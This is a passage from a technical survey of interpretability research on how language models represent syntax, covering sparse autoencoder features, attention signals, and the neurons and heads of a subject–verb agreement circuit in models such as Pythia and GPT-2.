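They also ran single tokens through the model with only a start marker before them. In a public dictionary for layer 8, 76% of the learned features became active on at least one isolated token. This is good evidence for the token-identity explanation, because an isolated "keys" has no clause around it and so no syntactic role. But any one of these features could still depend on syntactic role. A noun at the start of a text is often a subject, so a feature for likely subjects could respond to an isolated noun too. A feature that is active on an isolated "keys" might also be weaker when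 "keys" is an object.

### Why training favours features for tokens

A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct the activation at one token at a time. What counts is how much of the activation's length a property accounts for, since the loss consists of the squared error plus a penalty on activity. If a property contributes a component of length $r$, and a feature with a direction of length one reconstructs it with activation $f$, that component adds

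$$(r - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

to the loss. The best choice is $f = r - \lambda/2$, or zero if $r$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$.

Suppose $\lambda = 1$, the token "keys" contributes a component of length 4, and being a subject contributes a component of length 0.4 at right angles to it. The token feature activates at 3.5. The subject feature stays off, because reconstructing the subject component perfectly would reduce the squared error by only 0.16 and add 0.4 to the penalty. The language model might rely entirely on that short component to choose the verb, but the autoencoder's loss doesn't measure how much the language model uses a component.

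Frequency also matters, but alone it is a weak argument against features for roles, and the length of the component is a bigger problem. Dooms and Wilhelm found that many short token sequences are over a million times more common than an arbitrary sequence in a large collection of web text, and the autoencoder they studied was most accurate on the most common tokens. But most clauses have a subject, so a subject feature would also have many opportunities to reduce the autoencoder's error.

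Even a long component may not get a feature of its own. If the subject component had length 3 instead of 0.4, separate features for "keys" and for subjects would need activations of about 4 and 3, or 7 in total. A single feature pointing in the combined direction would need only $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5$. The penalty therefore favours features for "keys as a subject", "dogs as a subject" and so on, as long as the dictionary has room for them. Fixing the number of active features has a similar effect, because a combined feature uses up one of that number instead of two.

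This may partly explain why Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features for "the" in different contexts. It also means a model could mark all subjects along one direction while its dictionary contained no general subject feature.

### Moving the tokens into a table

If token features crowd out other features, it should help to store the token information somewhere else. Dooms and Wilhelm added a lookup table $T$ with one vector for each token in the vocabulary:

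$$\hat{x}_t = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x_t)\, d_i + T(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$. The table was initialised from the activation that each token produces on its own, then adjusted during training. The encoder still receives the full activation, so features can respond to tokens, but doing so improves the reconstruction much less.

At layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, autoencoders with the table reached the same accuracy as those without it, using about 25% fewer active features. No isolated token strongly activated more than 5% of their features. Dooms and Wilhelm also rated the complexity of 20 features from each of several dictionaries, without knowing which dictionary they came from. On a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep semantics), adding the table raised the average from 1.7 to 3.0 for the type that keeps a fixed number of active features. They treat the ratings as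 preliminary because the samples were small.

The table also helped in Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers. Replacing activations with their reconstructions worsens the model's predictions, and the table reduced this effect by about 41% at layer 12 and 22% at layer 20. These autoencoders had little training, so the exact figures may not be reliable, but the current token still seems to account for a useful part of the activation late in the network.

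The table is also useful for studying syntax because it can absorb most of the information about a word's class. "Keys" is nearly always a plural noun, so its table entry can include that fact. A feature that still separates "keys" as a subject from "keys" as an object would be a better candidate for representing a syntactic role than a typical feature in an ordinary dictionary. Dooms and Wilhelm did not look for such features. The table also covers only single tokens, so a feature in their dictionaries could still respond to a common pair such as "the keys".

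### What training adds to a random network

Random networks provide a baseline for learned features too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge which tokens the feature was active on. In many settings the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models.

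When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random embedding as a control, descriptions of the features were hardly better than chance. Consistent embeddings are evidently enough for a random network to produce features that are easy to describe, presumably because a description like "active on the word *keys*" is simple and correct. A high description score is therefore no evidence that a feature responds to anything beyond the token.

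The trained models did differ in how widely their features' activity spread over different tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy

$$H = -\sum_w p_w \log_2 p_w$$

where $p_w$ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token $w$, counted over its strongest examples. A feature that is active only on "keys" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is equally divided among eight tokens has an entropy of 3. (The base of the logarithm only sets the unit.) In the trained models, entropy increased with depth. In the random ones it was generally lower and did not show the same increase.

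So token identity explains less in later layers, and the difference comes from training. But the features might still respond to a word class rather than a syntactic role, since a feature for plural nouns would have high entropy, as would one for subjects. Features can also have high entropy without being meaningful, since the control with random embeddings had consistently high values.

### Features for reasoning that respond to phrases

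The most detailed test of the token-identity explanation concerns features for reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, looked for such features in the usual way. They compared worked solutions and other step-by-step reasoning with ordinary web text, and took the 100 features whose activations differed most. They did this for 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset in their main experiments.

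For each feature they calculated the token concentration, which is the share of its total activation that falls on 30 tokens:

$$C_i = \frac{\sum_{w \in \text{top } 30} A_i(w)}{\sum_{w} A_i(w)}$$

A feature's concentration is the share of its total activation that falls on its top 30 tokens, which are the tokens with the highest average activation. If a feature's activations add up to 200 and 120 of that falls on its top 30 tokens, its concentration is 0.6. Depending on the combination, between 30% and 78% of the selected features had a concentration above 0.5.

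This measure can be misleading when applied to syntax. A feature that responded to subjects could still have a high concentration, because "I", "he", "she", "we" and "they" are very common and nearly always subjects. A feature for plural nouns could have a low concentration, because its activation would be spread over thousands of nouns.

Ma and colleagues then inserted each feature's top tokens into unrelated passages. They put three tokens at the start, scattered them through the passage, or used them to replace random words. They also tried short sequences, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them. In the main experiments, 45% to 90% of the features became more active with at least one of these methods. In two appendix runs with Gemma-2 models, the figure was 43%.

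These percentages count effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations and use whichever method worked best for each feature. Both choices favour the token-identity explanation. With a minimum of 0.8 standard deviations, the range in the main experiments is 23% to 66%. An increase in activation also doesn't rule out an influence from context. To test for that influence in a supposed subject feature, one could insert "keys" once as a subject and once as an object and compare the feature's activations.

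The main experiments further tested 248 of the features that did not respond to inserted tokens. For each feature, a language model tried to write passages that activated it but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. The model succeeded for every feature. Many features responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases such as "We are given", so they still depended on wording, though on more than single tokens.

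Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why sparsity could lead to this result. In their simplified model, an activation has a component of length $a$ along one direction, for a recurring cue such as "wait". It also has a component for the rest of the reasoning, with an average squared length of $b^2$, spread evenly over $m$ other directions. Even with a perfect dictionary, the sparse code retains only $a - \lambda/2$ of the cue. Of the other component's squared length, it retains on average at most

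$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\, \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda \sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $m = 100$, the code keeps 75% of the cue's length and at most 1.4% of the other component's squared length.

Autoencoders may capture syntactic roles better than they capture reasoning. Reasoning can take many forms, while being a subject is a single relation that a model could mark along one direction. If it does, the autoencoder could keep the role as easily as a cue of the same length. Ma and colleagues chose their features for reasoning, so their percentages are not estimates for grammatical features, though their tests could also be used on those features.

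### A signal about names that depends on "and"

The indirect object task is closer to grammar. If John and Mary go to the store and John then gives something away, GPT-2 Small should name Mary as the recipient. Earlier work had found that some attention heads record which of the two names is repeated, and that this record includes a "positional signal" pointing to the name's first occurrence. Nobody knew whether the signal contained the name's position in the text, its distance from the repetition, or something like "the first of the two people who went to the store".

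Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers. They removed the features of layer 5 one at a time and found three that mattered for choosing the right name. All three seemed to be active on a repeated word that had earlier appeared next to "and". They differed in whether that word had come before or after "and". This suggested that the signal encodes only which side of "and" the repeated name first appeared on.

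Kissane and colleagues tested this without using the autoencoder. They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from other prompts:

- In one set of prompts they changed both names, added text at the beginning and added more text between the two occurrences of the repeated name. They kept the name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of its preference for the right name, on a scale where 0% is the result of removing the outputs altogether.
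- In the other set they only replaced "and" with "alongside". The model retained 43%.

This rules out absolute position and distance as the main content of the signal. The word "and" becomes a better explanation, but the signal might instead encode whether the name was the first or second member of a coordination, in which two equal phrases form a larger one. Replacing "and" changed the syntax as well as the word, because "John and Mary" is a coordination, while in "John alongside Mary" the second name belongs to a phrase that modifies the first.

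Prompts in which "and" joins clauses instead of names, such as "John left and Mary stayed", could help separate the two explanations, as could coordinations with a different linking word. The 43% that survived suggests that "and" is not the model's only source of information. Still, the signal seems to depend heavily on this one common word, even though it looked like a fairly abstract record of who was who.

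### Averaging over longer passages

If features focus on single tokens because autoencoders are trained to reconstruct the activations at single tokens, a different training target should reduce that focus. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained an autoencoder to reconstruct the average activation over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, and compared it with a standard autoencoder trained on the same text and the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B. They checked 1,000 features from each for a stable meaning or function that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could account for. With averaging, 34.8% of the features passed, compared with 17.2% for the standard autoencoder.

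Wang and colleagues also tested whether features could detect backtracking, where a writer abandons one approach and tries another. After they removed cues such as "wait", the features trained on averages still detected 66% of cases, while the standard features detected less than 5%. The training target therefore affects how much the features depend on individual words.

However, this is unlikely to help find features for syntactic roles. Almost every 32-token passage contains subjects and objects, so a feature that detects them would hardly vary between passages. To represent "dogs" as the subject, a feature has to connect the role to that word, and averaging removes most of the information about which activation came from which word. A word's role, or the form of the verb that follows, would be a better prediction target for finding syntactic features.

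### Massive activations and a test on agreement

Some features respond neither to a word nor to its role. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few positions, often the start of the text. These activations cause some attention heads to put most of their weight on those positions. Delisle and Tan (2026) studied ten models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* and found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers' activations lay along a single direction.

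An autoencoder must reconstruct this dominant direction accurately to achieve low error, but it can do so in many ways. Suppose the direction is $(1, 0)$. Two features with directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, each with an activation of 10, add up to $(12, 0)$. Removing the first leaves $(6, -8)$, which has a large second component that the removed feature had cancelled out. The language model's predictions get much worse, so the removed feature appears very important.

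Another training run can produce a different set of cancelling features. In five of the models, about 44 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in a second run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Researchers often choose features by how much damage their removal causes, but in these models that method mostly selects features that a second run did not reproduce.

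Delisle and Tan used subject–verb agreement to test whether a better ranking finds more useful features. They started from prompts in which a second noun, the distractor, stands between the subject and the verb. As an illustration, if the original were "The key to the cabinet", changing the subject would give "The keys to the cabinet", and changing the distractor would give "The key to the cabinets". The experiment itself used ten templates with 40 subject words and 20 distractors. They chose up to five of the top 50 features and copied their activations from each changed prompt into the original. An edit succeeded if copying from the prompt with the changed subject switched the model's preference between "is" and "are", and copying from the prompt with the changed distractor did not.

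| Model | Standard ranking | Without features along the dominant direction | The same, with edits twice as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9% | 49% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 32% | 73% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65% | 65% | 79% |

Randomly chosen features never succeeded in any model at normal strength. One feature was usually about as effective as five. Delisle and Tan tested the edits on templates and words they had not used to select the features. These results are better evidence for a grammatical feature than a plausible label is. In the first three models, a researcher using the standard ranking would have concluded that no such feature existed.

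The test doesn't show that the features respond to subjects, though. In these four models, the edit copied the activations at every token. If a feature responds to any plural noun, its activation would differ from the original at "keys" in one changed prompt and at "cabinets" in the other. Copying it would in effect mark one of the two nouns as plural, and the model's later layers would determine which noun the verb agrees with. The feature would pass the test without distinguishing subjects from other nouns.

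An edit at the last token alone would be more informative, because the feature would have to carry the subject's number to a position after the distractor. Delisle and Tan did this only for Pythia-160M, where every set of features failed. That could mean the model stores the information elsewhere or spreads it over more than five features.

Their findings are also a reason for some caution about the match Dooms and Wilhelm reported between short and full contexts. A few very large dimensions can make activations look similar even if they differ in every other dimension, and GPT-2 is one of the models with a strongly dominant direction.

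### Do neurons give a different answer?

Neurons avoid some of these problems. They come from training on next-word prediction, so no reconstruction loss has pushed them towards features for single tokens. Unlike coordinates of the residual stream, they are also natural units, because the nonlinear function $g$ applies to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change the output.

Some comparisons in which neurons looked much less useful than learned features used the MLP's output, a vector in the residual stream, instead of the neurons' own activations. With those activations, circuits of neurons can be about as small as circuits of learned features. The next section discusses a circuit of neurons for subject–verb agreement.

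*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* probed seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters for over 100 properties of text. In early layers, combinations of neurons represented many properties in superposition. Middle layers had neurons that the paper calls "seemingly" dedicated to higher-level properties of the context. Learned features show a similar pattern, becoming less specific to single tokens after the early layers. The higher-level properties need not be grammatical roles, however.

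More direct evidence about grammar comes from negative pre-activations, which researchers often ignore. A neuron's pre-activation is the weighted sum it computes before applying its activation function $g$. Many interpretability methods treat a negative pre-activation as "off", which is correct if $g$ is ReLU. But most modern models use smoother functions, such as GELU, which turns a pre-activation of −0.5 into about −0.15 and one of −3 into about −0.004. Two inputs with negative pre-activations can therefore lead to different outputs.

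In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) examined neurons that give very different values to similar inputs. They selected the 1% of neurons in each layer whose pre-activations deviated most from a bell curve, and set only the negative pre-activations to zero. Accuracy on two large collections of grammatical minimal pairs fell considerably in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and somewhat less in Qwen3 8B.

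As a control, the researchers did the same to enough other neurons to make the model equally bad at predicting text in general. This took between 20% and 50% of the neurons, depending on the model, and hardly affected grammar, so the original damage was fairly specific. In Llama, that damage was greatest when they changed the early layers, and subject-verb agreement was among the abilities that declined most.

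These neurons mostly separate words of different kinds. Kong and colleagues listed the pairs of similar inputs to which one neuron in Pythia-1.4B gave the most different values, and most of the pairs involved function words, such as "for" and "the". In Llama, the intervention mainly made it harder to predict determiners, auxiliaries, punctuation and particles. Nouns and verbs were not disproportionately affected.

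Prepositions and determiners are important cues to sentence structure, so a model that confuses "for" with "the" will have trouble finding the subject. The neurons could therefore be essential for grammar while responding only to the identity or class of the current word. Showing that they respond to roles would require finding that they distinguish a noun used as a subject from the same noun used as an object, which Kong and colleagues did not test.

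### What activates a unit and what it does to the output

A unit can respond to a token and still have a grammatical effect. For example, a neuron that is active on "keys" in every sentence might mark the noun as plural, which later makes "are" more likely. Conversely, a feature could respond to a complicated combination of cues and only make the word "the" more likely. What activates a unit and what the unit contributes therefore have to be determined separately.

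Liu and Deng calculate both directly from the weights. If $e_w$ is the embedding of token $w$ and $u_w$ is the vector that the unembedding matrix uses to score it, then

$$\text{input score}_i(w) = e_w \cdot w_i^{\text{enc}}, \qquad \text{output score}_i(w) = u_w \cdot \operatorname{norm}(d_i)$$

The input score measures how strongly the token's embedding activates feature $i$. The output score measures how much the feature raises the score of $w$ as the next token. Here "norm" is the rescaling the model applies before the unembedding. Liu and Deng counted a feature as tied to tokens if its top-scoring tokens were similar in spelling and meaning, as with "trust", "trusted" and "distrust", and scored clearly higher than the rest.

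In Llama 3.1 8B, early features mostly recognise the current token, while late ones mostly predict the next. By the input score, very many features in the first layers are tied to tokens, but hardly any are after the first third of the network. By the output score, almost no features are tied to tokens in the first layers, but over half are in the last layer. The shares depend on the threshold, but the trend was stable when Liu and Deng varied it.

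In Gemma 2, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, both scores are high at the beginning and end and lower in between. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether a feature in that model recognises a token or predicts it.

Liu and Deng checked the output scores by removing features on the passages that activated them most. Removing a feature tied to tokens changed its top token's score by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, while the median for comparable features not tied to tokens was 0.02 to 0.13. This confirms what the features contribute but doesn't test what activates them, because removing a feature only affects what comes after it.

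Researchers often test a supposed subject feature by its effect on the verb. An effect on "is" and "are" shows that the model uses the feature for agreement, but researchers have to examine the sentences in which the feature is active to tell whether it responds to subjects. Solinsky and Pakhomov's feature from the first MLP of Pythia, for example, can influence the verb but cannot distinguish subjects from objects.

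A feature that marked subjects might score low on both measures, because it would respond to many different nouns, and so match no particular embedding, and wouldn't need to make any particular next word more likely. Its main effect could be on attention, by changing the key vector at "keys" so that a head at "cabinet" can attend to the subject. Liu and Deng also calculate this kind of effect, by multiplying a feature's direction by the next layer's query and key matrices. They find that it is strongest in the middle layers, where the input and output scores link the fewest Gemma features to particular tokens.

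## Does the circuit for subject–verb agreement pick out the subject or any nearby noun?

To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a model needs to find the right noun and determine whether it is singular or plural. The token itself usually shows the noun's number. "Keys" is plural in nearly every sentence, and only a few nouns, such as "deer", depend on the surrounding words. But no token shows which noun the verb should agree with. "The keys to the cabinet" and "The cabinet for the keys" contain the same two nouns, but the first takes "are" and the second takes "is".

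A circuit for agreement could consist mostly of units that respond to plural nouns in any position and still use syntax to select which noun the verb agrees with. It could also select the noun with a simple rule, such as "take the first noun", which gives the right verb form most of the time.

### Circuits made of learned features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) developed a way to build circuits from learned features instead of whole heads or layers. They used a sparse autoencoder to split each activation into learned features and a remainder that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Keeping the remainder leaves the model's computation unchanged and lets the features and remainders serve as the nodes of a circuit.

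To find the nodes that matter for agreement, they used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let $m$ be the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". The effect of a node is the change in $m$ when activation patching replaces the node's value with its value from the other sentence.

Marks and colleagues kept the nodes whose average effect exceeded a threshold, and selected the links between nodes in a similar way. They then measured how much of the model's preference the circuit $C$ preserves when every other node takes its average value:

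$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node set to its average. About 100 nodes were enough to explain most of the preference in Pythia-70M, and about 500 in Gemma-2-2B. These figures leave out the first third of each circuit because Marks and colleagues found that early components usually process specific tokens, so it would not be fair to test them on different nouns from those used to find the circuit.

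They also annotated small circuits by hand for sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees". The circuits had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and each explained only about a fifth of the model's preference for the correct verb form. In both models, some features detect the main subject's number and promote matching verb forms. Others, labelled boundary detectors, are active where a relative clause or prepositional phrase begins or ends, and help move information about the subject's number to the last word before the verb.

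The label "boundary detector" is incomplete. The sentences in a pair differ only in the subject's number, so a feature with the same value in both would have zero effect and could not be part of the circuit. The features on "that" must therefore vary with the number of the noun before it.

Gemma also has features that Marks and colleagues call noun phrase number trackers. Their example is active throughout a noun phrase with a plural head, but switches off on a singular distractor phrase inside it. It is also active on words that have no number of their own, so it responds to more than plural nouns. But it tracks the number of the phrase's head, and the phrase can be an object as well as a subject. The same feature might be active on the object in "She knows the girls that the teacher sees".

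### Estimating effects with relevance patching

A large model has far too many features and neurons to patch one at a time. A common shortcut, attribution patching, multiplies the difference in a unit's activation $n$ between the two sentences by the slope of the output with respect to that activation:

$$\text{estimate}(n) = (n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{original}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial n}$$

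One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all units at once, but the slope at one point can be a poor guide to the effect of a large change. Suppose the patch would raise the pre-activation of a later GELU neuron from −0.75 to 3. The neuron's output would rise from −0.17 to about 3. But GELU is almost flat at −0.75, so the change estimated from the slope there is close to zero.

Marks and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging the slope over ten points between the two activations, which takes more computation. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) proposed relevance patching, which needs only one backward pass. It replaces the slopes with coefficients from a set of rules for tracing an output back through a network. GELU multiplies its input $z$ by a factor $\Phi(z)$ between 0 and 1, and the rule for GELU treats this factor as a constant. At $z = -0.75$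 the factor is about 0.23, so the estimated change in the example is 0.85, which is still too small but no longer zero.

On the task with Mary and John, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and relevance patching with real patching in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. On subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, the circuits found with relevance patching were about as faithful as those found with the ten-point average.

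Relevance patching's rule for attention treats the attention weights as constants, so it can miss units that mark syntactic roles. A unit can influence the verb by changing what a head copies from "keys", or by making the head attend to "keys" instead of "cabinet". Relevance patching measures only the first effect. A unit that marked "keys" as the subject but influenced the verb only by changing where the head attends would score zero.

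### Eighteen neurons and one attention head

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used relevance patching to look for agreement neurons in Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers of 8,192 MLP neurons each. Their main sentences have the form "The guard near the doctors" and use 16 nouns for human roles and six prepositions. The sentences come in pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The second noun, the distractor, is singular in some pairs and plural in others.

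Relevance patching supplied most of the candidates, and an earlier analysis with DAS supplied a few more. Yao and colleagues then removed three of the 21 candidates that made little difference. They describe the selection as involving several judgment calls. The resulting circuit has four parts. (Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so L13 H7 is head 7 of layer 13.)

| Part | Where it acts | What it does |
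|---|---|---|
| 10 neurons in layers 1–12 | the subject noun | become active if the noun is plural |
| attention head L13 H7 | the last token | copies the number to the last token |
| 3 neurons in layer 14 | the last token | promote the correct verb forms |
| 5 neurons in layers 14–15 | the last token | oppose the correct verb forms |

In "The guards near the doctor", the ten neurons respond at "guards". At "doctor", attention head L13 H7 reads the plural number from earlier in the sentence and adds it to the residual stream, where the later neurons convert it into a preference for "are", "were" and "have". The five opposing neurons weaken that preference. Replacing their activations with averages increased the preference for the correct verb by about a quarter.

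To test the circuit, Yao and colleagues measured how strongly the model prefers one verb form over the other. Let $b$ be the base sentence, $s$ the source sentence, and $v_b$ and $v_s$ the verb forms that suit them. The agreement gap is an average over all pairs:

$$G^b = \text{average of } \log \frac{p(v_b \mid b)}{p(v_s \mid b)}, \qquad G^s = \text{average of } \log \frac{p(v_b \mid s)}{p(v_s \mid s)}$$

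A model that handles agreement well has a positive $G^b$ and a negative $G^s$. Necessity and sufficiency then measure how far an intervention on the circuit $C$ moves the gap:

$$\text{Nec}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C \leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G^b}, \qquad \text{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^b - G^s}$$

Necessity is measured by setting every unit in the circuit to its average activation. The score is 100% if this removes the preference altogether. Sufficiency is measured by giving every unit its activation from the source sentence. The score is 100% if this has the same effect as changing the subject noun itself.

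In Pythia-1B, $G^b$ is 3.48 and $G^s$ is −3.48. The correct verb form is therefore typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one, since $e^{3.48} \approx 32$. Averaging the circuit's activations reduces the gap to 0.76, and swapping them reduces it to −2.29:

$$\text{Nec} = \frac{3.48 - 0.76}{3.48} = 78\%, \qquad \text{Suff} = \frac{3.48 - (-2.29)}{3.48 - (-3.48)} = \frac{5.77}{6.96} = 83\%$$

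After the averaging, the correct verb form is only about twice as probable as the wrong one. After the swap, the form that matches the source sentence is about ten times as probable as the other.

For comparison, Yao and colleagues intervened on L13 H7 together with all the MLP neurons in the same layers and positions, roughly 6,000 times as many as in the circuit. This raised necessity only to 83% and sufficiency to 88%. They left out the first MLP because averaging it at the subject damages the predictions too much. They suggest that this MLP may construct the number value and that the circuit transports it. That would fit Pythia's architecture, in which the first MLP receives input only from the current token.

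The swap covers the ten neurons at the subject, the attention head, and the later neurons. The head, L13 H7, has a sufficiency of 68% on its own, so much of the effect passes through it. Within its 256-dimensional output, DAS found a single direction with a sufficiency of 71%, while swapping the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect. The head evidently passes on grammatical number as one value. If syntactic roles matter to this circuit, they help determine which noun supplies that value.

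### Do the plural detectors respond only to subjects?

Yao and colleagues describe the ten neurons at the subject as plural detectors. They measured the neurons' activations on the singular and plural forms of 447 nouns, and on 144 words that are not nouns. One neuron in layer 5 had an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.10 on the other words. The other nine neurons showed the same pattern, and six of the ten were each the most plural-selective neuron in their layer.

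Every word in this test followed "The" at the start of a text. Yao and colleagues did not test the neurons on plural nouns in other roles, such as "guards" in "She saw the guards" or "doctors" in "The guard near the doctors". The results therefore show that the neurons distinguish plural nouns from other words, but not whether they distinguish subjects from objects.

The neurons probably respond to nouns in those roles too. One of them is in layer 1, where the model has had only one layer of attention to use context. The circuit also doesn't need the neurons to be selective, since the head could read only from the subject.

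The neurons at the end of the circuit behave differently. They act at the last token, which in these sentences is the distractor. One of them promotes plural verbs, and its activation averages 2.88 when the subject is plural and −0.06 when the subject is singular. Some of the sentences with singular subjects have plural distractors, so the second average would be well above zero if the neuron responded strongly to them. The neuron therefore follows the number of the subject, or of some earlier noun that coincides with the subject in these sentences, rather than the number of the distractor.

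### Which noun does the head read?

The circuit also controls the verb in constructions that the researchers had not used to find it:

| Sentence | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "The guard near the doctors" | 78% | 83% |
| "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86% | 89% |
| "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76% | 80% |
| "The guard" | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia, e.g. "The origins of Imagism" | 73% | 82% |

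It works about equally well with 13 new subject nouns and with 36 new pairs of verb forms, so it doesn't rely on a list of memorised nouns. However, the new nouns were also words for people, such as "lawyer" and "nurse".

These tests are weaker evidence about syntactic roles than their variety suggests. All 80 Wikipedia sentences begin with "The" followed by the subject noun, so the subject is the second word in every row of the table. In the sentences with relative clauses, the distractor is always singular, so a circuit that only detected whether the sentence contained a plural noun would also have passed.

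Variations on the original sentences are more informative. Yao and colleagues added an adjective before the subject ("The tall guard near the doctors"), an introductory word ("Apparently, the guard near the doctors") or a phrase giving a location ("At the office, the guard near the doctors"). Sufficiency was between 81% and 85% in all three cases.

In "At the office, the guard near the doctors", the subject is "guard", which is neither the second word nor the first noun. Changing "guard" to "guards" reversed the model's preference between singular and plural verbs, and most of the effect passed through the circuit. If the model took the verb's number from the first noun, the change would have had no effect, because "office" is singular in both versions.

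The circuit did much worse with an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The swap moved the gap only from 3.70 to 0.56, while changing the subject itself moved it to −3.87, so sufficiency was 42%. The model still strongly preferred the correct verb, so it must use other units in such sentences. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the last token may work only directly after a noun phrase. If so, this part of the circuit depends on the class of the current word as well as the subject's number.

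The route that grammatical number takes is another reason for caution. Yao and colleagues swapped what L13 H7 reads at one position at a time. On their scale, the effect was 0.38 for the subject and 0.18 for the preposition. "Near" has no number, so an earlier head must have copied the number of "guard" there. Neither step needs information about subjects, because the earlier head only has to read the noun before a preposition, and L13 H7 can then retrieve the number by attending to the preposition.

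The effect at the distractor was only 0.02, but the distractor is the same in both sentences of a pair, so the swap could not have changed its grammatical number. The small effect therefore does not show that the head is insensitive to the distractor's number.

### The heads change during training

Pythia-1B learned agreement long before this circuit formed. After 256 and 512 training steps, it always preferred singular verbs. After 2,000 of its 143,000 steps, it chose correctly for both sentences in 99% of pairs. At that stage, two heads in layer 15 did most of the copying, and L13 H7 contributed almost nothing. By step 18,000, L13 H7 had become the most important head.

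The number of neurons at the subject needed to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency also fell, from about 555 at step 2,000 to about 31 at the end of training. Many of the same neurons remained important but began to pass their information through L13 H7. The leading head also changed in six of ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M.

A head is therefore unlikely to be where a model stores the concept of a subject, because the same ability can move from one head to another. This move may also change how the model finds the noun. The layer 15 heads took the number almost entirely from the subject's position, while L13 H7 came to rely on the preposition as well, so two models with the same accuracy could choose the noun by different rules.

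### Three features that promote plural verbs

Solinsky and Pakhomov used learned features to study agreement in Pythia-70M, and measured the model's preference for singular or plural forms across 367 verbs. Three of their features all make plural verbs more likely but relate to the subject in different ways. The name 4:attn:429 means feature 429 of attention layer 4, again counting from zero.

| Feature | Effect when the researchers change it | What it follows in ordinary sentences |
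|---|---|---|
| 0:mlp:134 | makes the later verb singular or plural | plural nouns |
| 4:attn:429 | promotes plural verbs | the main subject, when other words separate it from the verb |
| 4:mlp:961 | strongly promotes plural verbs | the noun inside the relative clause |

0:mlp:134 is the feature from the first MLP that cannot distinguish subjects from objects. To measure its influence, Solinsky and Pakhomov took sentences with a plural subject and set only this feature to its value from the singular version. At the last token, a feature that promotes plural verbs then moved 75% of the way to its value in the singular sentence.

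The second feature, 4:attn:429, is more likely to be responding to the subject. In long sentences such as "The birds that I saw eating the worms in the park this morning", it activates on every token after the subject if the subject is plural. Information about the subject's number reaches the last token partly through the word right after the subject, such as "that" or "in". This matches the role of the preposition in Yao and colleagues' circuit and the features on "that" in Marks and colleagues' circuits. Even in the long sentences, all the important features were on the subject, the word after it or the last token.

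Without intervention, the value of the third feature, 4:mlp:961, at the end of "The man that the dog sees" depends on whether "dog" is singular or plural, so the model does not use it for agreement with the main subject, "man". When the researchers activated the feature there, it strongly promoted plural verbs, as a feature for agreement with "man" might, but this effect does not reliably show what the feature responds to. It could be tracking the subject of the relative clause or the nearest noun. At this position, it could even be responding to "sees" as opposed to "see".

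When the relative clause has just begun, as in "The man that the dog", the relevant noun is the last token and its number is already in the residual stream. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that the model uses a circuit here that doesn't need attention to retrieve the number, so the verb in effect agrees with the current word.

"The men near the dog" and "The men that the dog" both end in "the dog", but the next verb should agree with "men" in the first and "dog" in the second. The model has to use the word "near" or "that" to decide whether the verb takes its number from the current word, "dog", or the earlier one, "men".

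### Plural is marked and singular is the default

Solinsky and Pakhomov expected to find one feature for singular nouns and another for plural nouns, but they found only plural features, apart from some singular ones in the long sentences. They conclude that the model marks plural nouns and treats a noun without the mark as singular. Similarly, a feature that selects singular verbs is active by default, and the main effect of a plural subject is to suppress it.

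They repeated the analysis on the embeddings of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Only one of the features that substantially affected the verb was higher for singular nouns, and it was in Llama. The table shows the effect of each model's strongest number feature in sentences like "The man in the park". A score of 1 means changing the feature had the same effect as changing the noun.

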